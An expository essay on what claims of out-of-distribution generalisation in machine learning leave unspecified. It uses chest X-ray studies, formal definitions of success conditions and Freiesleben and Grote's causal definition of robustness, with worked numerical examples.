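# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a testable claim: what it leaves unspecified and what robustness definitions add

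## What does it mean to say that a model generalises out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to work on data that differ from its training data. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to a large set of examples. It takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its value is in predicting new cases, some of which differ from the training data much more than others. An X-ray taken next week at the hospital that supplied the training data, on the same machine and from the same sort of patient, is new only in that it was not among the training examples. An X-ray from another country may differ in the equipment, the patients and the habits of the doctors who labelled it.

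In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the usual definition. Generalisation is in-distribution (ID) when the process that generates the training examples is indistinguishable from the process that generates the test examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) in every other case. His example is a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents are an ID test, while requests from ordinary users, which have shorter sentences and more colloquial wording, are an OOD test. Because OOD means only "not ID", a pneumonia model's OOD inputs include both scans of patients slightly older than those in its training data and photographs of cats.

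### Risk and held-out data

Write X for the input, Y for the correct label and f for the model. A probability distribution P over pairs (X, Y) fixes how often each combination of image and label occurs, and the training distribution is the one that supplies the training examples. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one for classification is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

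R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the pair (X, Y) comes from P.

With the simple loss just described, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Nobody has all the data that P could produce, so developers estimate R_P(f) rather than compute it exactly. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes how they randomly divide their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to help choose its settings, and a test set held out until the end. The average loss on the test set is a fair estimate of R_P(f), since a model that had merely memorised its training examples would do badly there. Developers can also calculate how uncertain the estimate is. For a model with 92% accuracy on 1,000 independent test images, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points.

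All of this depends on the test images coming from P. Let Q be a target distribution, meaning a different distribution on which someone claims that the model works. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk there as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f),

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. The equation is true by definition, but it separates what a held-out test measures from what it leaves untouched. A larger held-out set narrows the uncertainty about R_P(f) and carries no information about Δ. Imagine two models that agree on every image the first hospital could produce and disagree on images from a scanner it does not own. Their held-out scores will match however many test images the developers collect, and at a hospital with that scanner one of the models may be excellent and the other useless.

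Held-out scores can therefore support a claim about a new hospital only if we also assume that its data resemble the test set. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, say that this assumption often fails in clinical practice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared performance across hospitals using 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia; guessing yields 0.5. A model trained on NIH images reached 0.750 on held-out NIH images, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is weak evidence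 because only 39 radiographs there showed pneumonia, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

Zech and colleagues also trained a model on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. It had the study's best held-out score, 0.931 on a mixture of the two sources, but scored only 0.815 in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the mixture. Another network identified the source hospital from the image with over 99.9% accuracy for both sources. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates explained the gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from its training sources. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one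 source as at the other, the held-out score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The score of 0.931 was a correct estimate of performance on the original mixture, where the hospital itself predicts the disease.

### How distributions differ

The joint distribution of images X and labels Y factors as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y). P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given an image, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images given a label. The common names for distribution shifts are based on which factor changes and which stays the same.

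In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a chest clinic might start seeing more women, or its staff might X-ray patients from the front when the training images were taken from behind. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats view position as a well-documented source of shift and therefore uses a single view throughout. A change of scanner is usually classed as covariate shift too, but this assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. If a lower-resolution scanner blurs out the faint shadows needed for a diagnosis, an image that looks clear will come from a sick patient more often than before, so P(Y|X) changes too.

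Label shift changes how frequent the labels are while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same. Suppose a model catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Its accuracy is 90% at any prevalence, but the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia falls from about 82% at the Mount Sinai rate of 34.2% to about 10% at the NIH rate of 1.2%. Whether the model "still works" after such a shift depends on which of these two measures the speaker means.

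Under concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes, so the same image would get a different label. For example, two hospitals may disagree on whether a faint opacity counts as pneumonia. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and attribute it to differences in annotation policy or annotator experience. In the pneumonia study, curators labelled the Indiana data by reading the reports by hand, and a different language-processing program labelled each of the other two datasets. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, present evidence that poor transfer between chest X-ray datasets comes from a shift in the labels and not in the images. Where that is so, more robust image processing will not help, because a fixed model given only the image cannot match both hospitals when they label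 the same radiograph differently.

The formula for a shift is a more reliable guide than its name, because papers use the same name for different conditions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define label shift with P(Y|X) held fixed, whereas Zhao and Castro and colleagues hold P(X|Y) fixed. These conditions are not interchangeable, because if a disease becomes rarer but looks the same as before, a given shadow is weaker evidence of it, and P(Y|X) must change. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with COVID-19 variants whose symptoms changed between 2020 and 2022, but this is a change in P(X|Y), which the standard definition holds fixed. Such confusion matters in practice because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a change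 in prevalence but may badly degrade the model if the inputs have changed instead.

Real shifts also rarely occur alone. A change in which patients a study admits can produce all three kinds of shift at once, according to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*. So even the claim that "the model generalises under covariate shift" specifies only the type of change, not which hospital it applies to or how large the change is.

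### A predicate with hidden arguments

Whether a model "generalises out of distribution" depends on hidden arguments, which are items that affect the truth of a sentence but that the sentence omits. Similarly, nobody can say whether a house "is insured" without knowing against what and up to what sum. Freiesleben and Grote make the same observation about the word "robust". People call a coffee machine robust as if that were a property of the machine alone, but the word has no testable content until someone specifies what may change around the machine.

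An invented illustration shows the hidden arguments at work. A model for reading chest X-rays scores 92% on held-out data from its own hospital, 85% at a second hospital and 61% at a third. One reader runs the second hospital, can live with a loss of ten points, and concludes that the model generalises out of distribution. Another reader wants a product for all three hospitals and concludes that it does not. They agree on every number, and further testing at these hospitals would not bring them together. Each has completed the sentence differently, and other completions are possible:

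| Where the model must work | Largest fall allowed from 92% | Does it generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital | 10 points | Yes: it falls 7 |
| Second hospital | 5 points | No: it falls 7 |
| Second and third, each judged separately | 10 points | No: it falls 31 at the third |
| Second and third, averaged | 20 points | Yes: it falls 19 on average |

Freiesleben and Grote object that OOD generalisation "lacks a proper operationalization of its success conditions", meaning that nobody has said what must be true for the claim to count as met. The term leaves unspecified which distribution the model should generalise to, how strictly to judge a drop in performance, and whether the model must also generalise in-distribution. They prefer to speak of robustness, and maintain that their own definition of it supplies the missing conditions. Their objection applies to the claim when it is made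 without these details. A study that reports accuracy at a named hospital has already supplied some of them, but the problem returns when someone summarises the study by saying that the model generalises.

The table's two columns list the choices that the first two omissions leave open. The second omission also leaves open which performance measure the drop is in. When Zech and colleagues tested their NIH-trained model at Mount Sinai, its AUC fell by only 0.055, and it still ranked patients tolerably. But its predicted probabilities were useless, with a calibration slope of 10.4. This slope compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and should be close to 1.

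For the third omission, suppose that the developers in the illustration retrain their model and the new version scores 80% at all three hospitals, which is twelve points lower than before at home and nineteen points higher at the third hospital. Someone who looks only at the drop in score between home and the other hospitals will call the new model perfect, but would also call a model that scored 55% everywhere perfect. If they also require good ID performance, they will first ask whether 80% is good enough.

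The list should also include the training distribution, which the complaint takes for granted. The 85% at the second hospital is an OOD result only if that hospital's images come from a different distribution than the training data. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai radiographs were OOD for the model trained on NIH images, which scored 0.695 on them. The model trained on both sources scored 0.805, but the radiographs were not OOD for that model. When developers do not disclose their training data, an outsider cannot tell whether a test score is an OOD result.

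A claim that leaves all this unspecified cannot be refuted, because no observation would contradict it. A defender can reply to the 61% that the third hospital was never meant, or that a fall of 31 points is acceptable for so different a place, and nothing in the original sentence rules out either reply. If the sentence means that the model works on some other distribution to some degree, it is true of nearly every model, since one can always choose a mild enough change or a generous enough allowance. No model that has learned anything works on every distribution, because reversing all the labels on the same radiographs would turn 92% accuracy into 8%. Arjovsky therefore calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. The claim can be refuted once the missing items are specified. For example, the 61% at the third hospital refutes the claim that this model, trained on data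 from the first hospital and 92% accurate on held-out data from there, loses no more than ten points at either of the other two.

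## Why do published definitions leave the success conditions open?

The claim that a model generalises out of distribution does not specify the target distribution, the acceptable loss, or whether the model must also do well in-distribution. A definition could settle these in advance, but only one of the five compared below, which date from 2021 to 2026, sets the acceptable loss.

### What five definitions specify

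Many researchers define OOD generalisation as a search for the best model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a problem OOD whenever the training and test distributions differ, and define the goal as finding the model with the lowest expected loss under the test distribution. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, look for the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of target distributions. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), this min-max form is typical.

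Other papers define what a given model must do to succeed. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) study neural networks that learn algorithms, such as those for finding the shortest path through a graph. They say a model generalises from a training distribution to a test distribution if its OOD risk "remains comparable" to its ID risk. They name three kinds of shift (longer inputs, larger numbers and inputs that an adversary has slightly altered) but give no numerical threshold for "comparable".

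Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, does use a symbol for the allowance. An algorithm achieves "causal OOD generalization" if there is some ε > 0 such that, in every environment e,

R^e ≤ R* + ε.

Here R^e is the algorithm's risk in environment e, and R* is the lowest achievable risk under the causal mechanism that links inputs to labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) sets a threshold instead. A learned rule "generalizes to" a named target distribution if it gives the right answer there with probability at least 1 − ε, for an ε chosen beforehand.

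| Definition | Target distribution | Loss allowed | ID performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Any one that differs from the training distribution | Not stated; the best model wins | Not mentioned |
| Ye and colleagues | A set, usually unknown | Not stated; the best worst case wins | Counts, since the set includes the training environments |
| Hashemi and colleagues | One, with three kinds of shift named | OOD risk "comparable" to ID risk | Only as the point of comparison |
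| Fokoué | Every environment in a set | Some ε above the lowest achievable risk | Counts, since the limit also applies in the training environments |
| Aaronson and colleagues | One, named | Error of at most a chosen ε | The rule must fit every training example |

The X-ray model described earlier has 92% accuracy at its home hospital, 85% at a second hospital and 61% at a third. Readers can disagree about whether 85% is comparable to 92%, but once they agree on ε, the threshold of Aaronson and colleagues determines whether the model passes. At ε = 0.2, it passes at the second hospital and fails at the third. At ε = 0.1, it fails at both.

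### An allowance that every model can meet

Fokoué's formula looks equally exact, but it only requires that some ε exists. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and a largest value B. For classification errors, B is 1. No risk can then exceed B, and R* cannot be negative, so in every environment

R^e ≤ B ≤ R* + B.

Every algorithm therefore meets the definition with ε = B. An X-ray model that got every diagnosis wrong at every hospital would have a risk of 1 and would still achieve causal OOD generalisation with ε = 1.

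The models that Fokoué wants to exclude also satisfy the definition. A theorem in the same paper states that any predictor using spurious features, whose relation to the label changes between environments, has a worst-case risk R_max above R*, and so fails. But setting ε = R_max − R* makes that predictor satisfy the definition. In one of Fokoué's simulations, a classifier relies on a colour that matches the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. Its test accuracy is 14%, while a classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% in both training and test. If R* is the shape classifier's error of 0.15, the colour classifier satisfies the definition with ε = 0.71.

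Fokoué adds that ε must be the same in every environment. This requirement can rule out a model only if the loss is unbounded and there are infinitely many environments, because the risk could then grow without limit. The theorem seems to rely on a much stricter standard, a worst-case risk equal to R*, which amounts to ε = 0. Hardly any model trained on a finite sample would meet that standard. A useful standard lies between these two, so someone has to choose a value for ε.

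Aaronson and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing ε first and then working out how many training examples are enough. That number depends on ρ, the smallest ratio of training probability to target probability among events with a target probability of at least ε. If ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, any rule that errs on 5% of target cases must also err on at least 0.5% of training cases, so a sample large enough to expose an error rate of 0.5% will rule it out. Lowering ε to 0.01 would require at least five times as many examples, even if ρ stayed the same. When the target distribution includes cases that never occur in training, ρ can be zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that this is usual in practice. Even then, anyone with labelled target data can check whether a rule's error rate is below ε.

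### Objectives and pass marks

The definitions of Yu and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues are objectives, meaning that they give a quantity to minimise. One candidate model will always have the lowest risk, even if all of them are useless. If three models score 52%, 55% and 58% at a new hospital, the third is the best available, but a clinic still does not know whether to use it. A pass mark is a condition, such as "risk of at most 0.1 at this hospital", that can be checked for one model without comparing it to others. All three models in this example fail that condition.

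Generalisation bounds also contain an ε, but it is a calculated value rather than a pass mark. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) gives their general form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss under the target distribution is at most the training loss plus ε. The calculation may use the sample size and the discrepancy between the two distributions, and ε could come out as 0.02 or 0.6. The user must still decide whether a loss that much higher is acceptable.

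### Reasons that authors give

Developers do not know where their model will be used. Yu and colleagues note that test data are unlikely to be available beforehand, and Ye and colleagues that the full set of target distributions is generally unknown. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that this problem is worse for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Nobody can list in advance all the shifts such a model will meet. Its training data are also often undisclosed. Training happens in several stages, so a coding request in an unusual format may be ID for the initial training on general text but OOD for the later training on instructions and responses.

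This is a good reason not to promise success everywhere, but a developer can still claim that a model works at two named hospitals and make no claim about a third. That reason also doesn't explain why the tolerance is missing. Wang and colleagues treat deployment as open-ended, yet they count an input as handled only if the model's expected loss on it is at most ε. They give ε no value, but a user could supply one without knowing every future input.

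Authors also say that the acceptable loss depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. No single number in a general definition could suit both, but a definition can include a parameter, as that of Aaronson and colleagues does. Anyone who uses a parameter knows that a number is missing, whereas an author and a reader can take "comparable" to mean different numbers without noticing.

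Freiesleben and Grote also discuss why research on robustness has split into separate strands. They accept that people want robustness for different purposes. Resistance to adversarial attacks may be vital for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist has more reason to worry that people will change their behaviour in response to the predictions. But Freiesleben and Grote think their definition captures a structure common to many of the phenomena called "robustness", so they reject the suggestion that the word is a vague umbrella term. They also deny that robustness reduces to generalisation, extrapolation or uncertainty. Extrapolation, for instance, requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay fixed, and robustness does not.

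Finally, they briefly mention that publication incentives may play a part, since authors who want to appear at major machine learning conferences do better with a concise applied problem than with an overarching theory. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, similarly suspect that strong results lead authors and reviewers to excuse weak arguments, and that overworked reviewers let imprecise language through. They call this speculation, and neither pair offers data. Of all these explanations, the variety of purposes applies most directly to OOD generalisation, since it is also why no single tolerance fits every use.

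### Reasons that can be inferred

Other reasons follow from how researchers work, although the researchers who proposed these definitions do not offer them. A training algorithm needs a quantity it can keep reducing, and a pass mark gives it no direction once the model has passed, so papers that propose training methods tend to define an objective. To show that a method is an improvement, researchers need only rank it against other methods. Yu and colleagues mention choosing a suitable model from a pool as one use of OOD evaluation, which is also a matter of ranking.

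Ranking models requires a target distribution, even though it doesn't require a tolerance. Ye and colleagues show why with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in a way that varies between environments. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training data, with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. They held out each of three environments in turn, and the ordinary model did better on the held-out environment every time. But the invariant model had better worst-case accuracy over the full set of target distributions. A claim of "better OOD generalisation" could therefore be true of either model, depending on which target distributions it refers to.

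Researchers might also keep a target vague so that nobody can train for it. Researchers have trained for a known target before, on VQA-CP, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. Its designers re-split an existing dataset so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most published methods exploited this difference. Where the usual answer in training was "no", a model could score well by answering mostly "yes". A method that produced answers at random beat the state of the art on some types of question. Almost all the methods had also used the test set to choose between versions of a model.

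A more explicit definition would have helped more than a vague one. The problem arose from what developers knew about the test data, and benchmark designers can withhold those details while still publishing the tolerance. Most authors measured in-distribution (ID) performance only after retraining their model on the original, more balanced dataset, so their ID and out-of-distribution results came from two different copies of the model. When Teney and colleagues tested methods on ID data without this retraining, accuracy dropped significantly. A stated requirement that the same model do well on both kinds of data would have exposed the problem much sooner.

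### What an open-ended term is good for

A term can be useful without success conditions. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow "suitcase word" from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for a word that has several meanings, and "generalization" is one of their examples. Its technical sense is doing well on held-out data, but it can also mean that a result transfers from one population to another, or from an experiment to the real world. They accept that such words are useful in ordinary speech and as names for an aspiration, as when a university department is called "artificial intelligence".

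"OOD generalisation" can name a research aim in the same way. It brings together people who work on X-rays, wildlife photographs and toxic comments, whose models all fail when the data change. At an early stage, nobody may know what level of performance is attainable, and a required tolerance would be little more than a guess. Yu and colleagues use the term this way in their survey. They start with a broad objective but insist that researchers must restrict the types and degrees of shift, and they want evaluation to identify both whether and where a model performs well.

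The defence fails when a paper uses the term to report a result. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that conflating the meanings of "generalization" leads people to overestimate what current systems can do. Hashemi and colleagues define success as OOD risk comparable to ID risk, but they report "state-of-the-art" OOD generalisation on eleven tasks. That claim ranks their model against earlier ones, and a model can beat all its predecessors while its OOD risk remains far above its ID risk.

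*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) contains a clearer case, in an appendix that responds to a reviewer. The experimenters trained HERALD, a method for detecting harmful prompts to language models, on one collection of prompts and tested it on others. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. HERALD's F1 was 4 to 8 points lower than its in-distribution results. Because its relative drop was smaller than that of two baseline methods, they concluded that the features it relies on are robust to distributional shift. The same reasoning would call the features robust if HERALD had lost a third of its score and the baselines had lost half. Readers who know how large a drop they can tolerate can use the measured drops, but the appendix gives no standard for calling the features robust.

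A result on one target may also be a poor guide to results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, observe that studies of large language models typically use a single OOD dataset. They tested models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several OOD datasets over the course of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They then removed the part of each score that ID performance could predict and checked whether the remainders were correlated. For any two datasets, the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on the model. Someone who reads "generalises out of distribution" in a summary therefore cannot assume that the result holds for a different dataset.

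Deployment calls for a tolerance that comes from the use itself. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works one out in the context of aircraft certification. The tolerance ε limits the gap between a model's measured error and its true error. It must be no larger than the difference between the required generalisation error and the required rate of missed detections, since a larger one results in a "failed detection confirmation". The number of samples then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. To keep the probability of exceeding ε below δ, it is enough to have

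n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, a tolerance of five percentage points requires 738 samples, and a tolerance of one point requires 18,445. For a claim about a new hospital, every sample must be a labelled image from that hospital.

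## How does the robustness definition fill the blanks?

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between two things, one of which must stay fairly stable while the other changes. The robustness target, T, is what must stay stable. For a model that reads chest X-rays, it might be accuracy in use, meaning the share of correct diagnoses among the patients the model meets once a clinic has adopted it. The modifier, M, is what changes, such as the distribution of those patients' X-rays. T is robust to M if

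d_T(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α_T for every m in D_M.

Here D_M is the modifier domain, the set of changes that the claim covers. The distance function d_T measures how much the robustness target, T, has changed. The tolerance, α_T, is the largest change in T that still counts as success. T | do(M = m) is the value that T would take if someone set M to m, and T alone is its initial value under training conditions.

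The X-ray model from the earlier sections is 92% accurate at its home hospital, 85% at a second hospital and 61% at a third. A complete robustness claim about it has five entries:

| Place in the definition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robustness target T | Accuracy in use, initially 92% |
| Modifier M | The distribution of images the model meets |
| Modifier domain D_M | The distribution at the second hospital |
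| Distance d_T | Absolute difference in percentage points |
| Tolerance α_T | 10 points |

This claim is true because accuracy changes by only 7 points. If the domain also includes the third hospital, where accuracy changes by 31 points, the claim is false, because one failure anywhere in the domain is enough to make it false.

### Four features of the definition

A robustness claim must specify at least what is robust (the target, T) and what it is robust to (the modifier, M). Both can come from almost any stage in a model's development and use, as long as M comes before T, since otherwise changing M could not affect T. The modifier could be the training algorithm or the amount of training data, and the target could be the model's individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them. Freiesleben and Grote consider performance in deployment the most important target.

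Robustness is also causal. A target is robust if it would remain stable were someone to manipulate the modifier, whether or not anyone ever does. The notation do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, distinguishes setting M to m from observing that M equals m. A hospital might X-ray patients who can stand on a fixed machine and everyone else at the bedside on a portable one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the fixed machine's images and 75% of the portable machine's. The 15-point gap combines the effect of the machine with the effect of sicker patients. If staff X-rayed the standing patients with the portable machine and the model was right on 88% of those images, then do(machine = portable) would lower accuracy by only 2 points for these patients. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model's accuracy on them is robust to the change of machine.

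The domain is limited because a target rarely stays the same under every possible change. If no change to M affected T, M would not be a cause of T, and Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness would be "trivially given". They are interested in cases where M can affect T but does not change it much within D_M. The last feature is the tolerance. Few applications need perfect stability, and a higher tolerance makes the claim easier to satisfy.

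### Adversarial robustness as a special case

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model get it wrong. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice can make a model classify a mole as a malignant tumour with high confidence. To express resistance to such attacks with the definition, take one image x₀ and let the modifier be the image itself. The domain is every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, which is a ball of radius ε around x₀. The target is the label that the model f predicts, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes, and the tolerance is 0. The condition then becomes

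f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in the ball,

which is the usual definition of adversarial robustness at a single input. In this formula ε limits the change to the input. In the definition of Aaronson and colleagues, discussed earlier, ε limits the error rate, so a small ε there makes the claim harder to satisfy, while a small ε here makes it easier.

The condition doesn't depend on whether f(x₀) is correct. A model that labels an image of a diseased lung healthy passes if it also labels every nearby image healthy. To include correctness, we can make accuracy in use the target and let the domain contain every distribution that an attacker could produce by changing each image by at most ε. Arjovsky points out that the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another) between each of these and the training distribution is at most ε. The two versions can give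 different results. If the best attack turns 3% of correct answers into wrong ones and changes no other predictions, the predictions on those images are not robust, but accuracy in use is robust at a tolerance of 5 points.

### Two predictors and two kinds of distance

A small example adapted from Arjovsky shows how the verdict depends on what we enter. The task is to predict a number Y from two inputs, X1 and X2. X1 is a standard normal variable, and

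Y = X1 + N1,
X2 = βY + N2,

where N1 and N2 are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it. One could think of Y as the severity of an illness, X1 as exposure to whatever causes it, and X2 as a symptom score. The first equation holds everywhere, but β differs between environments, perhaps because hospitals record the symptom differently. In training, β = 1.

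Consider predictors of the form aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations above into the error gives

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − bβ)X1 + (1 − bβ)N1 − bN2.

The three variables on the right are independent and have variance 1, so the expected squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

R(β) = (1 − a − bβ)² + (1 − bβ)² + b².

Predictor A is (X1 + X2)/2, which has the lowest possible risk at β = 1 and which ordinary least squares would find given unlimited training data. Predictor B is X1 alone. The modifier is the distribution, which β determines, and d_T is the absolute difference in risk.

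The table also gives a shift distance, which measures how far apart two data distributions are. Here it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data from one can be told apart from data from the other. Only the distribution of X2 given Y depends on β, and the divergence from the training distribution is (β − 1)².

| β | Shift distance from training | Risk of A | Change in A's risk | Risk of B | Change in B's risk |
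|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The distributions at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 are equally far from the training distribution, but A's risk changes three times as much at 0.5 as at 1.5. B's risk does not change however far the distribution moves. The shift distance depends only on the data, while d_T also depends on the model and the chosen target. A shift distance can help describe a domain, such as every distribution with a divergence of at most 0.25, but it cannot replace d_T. For example, "The new hospital's data are close to ours" describes the domain but not how much the model's accuracy will change there.

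Suppose the domain is every β from 0.5 to 1.5 and the tolerance is 0.4. A passes because its largest change on this domain is 0.375, at β = 0.5. It fails if we lower the tolerance to 0.2, or if we keep the tolerance at 0.4 and extend the domain to β = −1. B passes on every domain, even with a tolerance of 0.

Yet A is the better predictor throughout the narrow domain, where its risk never exceeds 0.875 and B's is always 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the definition accepts B and rejects A, even though B is worse in every environment the user cares about. A ceiling of 0.6 on training risk would reverse this, because A's training risk is 0.5 and B's is 1. Freiesleben and Grote expect a model to perform well in-distribution before anyone asks about robustness, but their inequality doesn't include this requirement.

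An absolute difference also counts improvement as change. If the domain runs from β = 1 to β = 1.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, A fails because its risk falls by up to 0.125. Someone who objects only to increases in risk could replace the absolute difference with max(0, new risk − old risk). This is closer to what a clinic wants to know, although it is not a mathematical distance, since it can be 0 for two different risks and depends on their order. For explanations or individual predictions, a change in either direction may be unwelcome, so a symmetric distance makes more sense.

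Since β has no effect on B's risk, B's robustness is of the kind that Freiesleben and Grote call trivial. It is trivial to verify once we have B, but B may be very hard for a learning algorithm to find. For Arjovsky, this robustness is the goal. He lets β take any real value, so that X1 alone is the only linear predictor whose worst-case risk is finite, and he calls it the causal explanation of Y. His two training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. In both, X2 predicts Y better than X1 does, so a method that minimises average training error will rely on X2. To find B, a method has to detect that the relation between X2 and Y varies and discard X2 for that reason.

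### Places for values

Freiesleben and Grote say that their paper supplies the success conditions that OOD generalisation lacks. The main objection is that their definition includes parameters for these conditions but leaves them unspecified. They write that a good domain is "up to the user and is always context dependent". The tolerance also depends on context, and they call the domain, the distance and the tolerance the "fine-tuning parameters" of a robustness study. The two readers who disagreed about the X-ray model could both accept the definition and still disagree, because they would choose different domains.

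The definition itself settles two matters. It compares performance with an initial state, so a fall from 92% to 85% counts as 7 points whatever competing models achieve. It also requires the condition to hold at every member of the domain, which rules out averaging over the second and third hospitals. But a user can still bring averaging back by choosing a domain whose only member is an equal mixture of images from the two hospitals, in which case the model passes at a tolerance of 20 points.

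OOD generalisation could have the same places. Let 𝒬 be a set of target distributions and say that a model f generalises from P to 𝒬 with tolerance α if

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ α for every Q in 𝒬.

When the target is risk, Aaronson and colleagues' definition of OOD generalisation is as precise as the robustness definition. It states a target distribution and an error limit without changing the term. Missing success conditions are therefore a good reason to specify OOD claims, but a weak reason to replace "generalisation" with "robustness", because a developer who says only that a model "is robust" leaves out just as much.

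Researchers who study complex systems had made a similar point earlier. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to David Alderson and John Doyle, who called a [property] of a [system] robust if it is [invariant] under a [set of perturbations]. Their brackets mark what has to be specified before anyone can study the question. For example, nobody can say whether bacteria are robust without specifying the species and environment, the property (growth or movement), the allowed changes in temperature or nutrients, and how to measure invariance. Schwarze and colleagues replace "invariant" with a measure of insensitivity, because in practice properties almost always change at least a little.

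Their review also suggests a good reply to the objection. Studies had seemed to contradict each other about what makes a network robust. Dunne and colleagues found that food webs, in which links show which species eats which, withstand the loss of species better when they are denser, while Vieira and Almeida-Neto found that networks of species that benefit each other do so better when they are sparser. Schwarze and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements disappear once each study states its system, its performance measure and its perturbations, because the studies addressed different questions. A definition that leaves all three blank was enough to show this. The two readers of the X-ray results could similarly discover within a minute that they agree about every measurement but disagree about the domain.

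No single tolerance suits every use, so a general definition has to leave the value open, but it can require the claim to state one. Fokoué's definition doesn't, which is why every model with a bounded loss satisfies it. The robustness definition makes the tolerance part of the claim, so if a developer sets it at 100 percentage points, anyone who reads the claim will see that it rules nothing out.

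*Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) defines robustness without naming a domain. A classification is robust at an input if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that input. In ordinary geometry, that means any region with the input strictly inside it, however small. If a classifier gives every label a score that varies continuously with the input, and picks the label with the highest score, then every input without an exact tie has such a neighbourhood and counts as robust. This includes images whose label would change with an invisible amount of noise. The problem is the same as Fokoué's, except that the domain, rather than the tolerance, can be chosen to fit the model.

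Pichler and Tagliaferri are aware of this. They report that an earlier account by Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses ordinary Euclidean neighbourhoods, so too many models count as robust. They instead let the modeller decide which regions count as neighbourhoods. In one example, a classifier labels five of eight images of handwritten digits as 8s, and the modeller marks three of the five as clear cases. The smallest suitable system of neighbourhoods then contains only the empty set, the set of those three images and the set of all eight. The three clear images are robustly classified as 8s, and the other two are not. No image is robustly classified as a 7, because the modeller marked no clear 7s. If the modeller had counted every set of images as a neighbourhood, every classification would have been robust.

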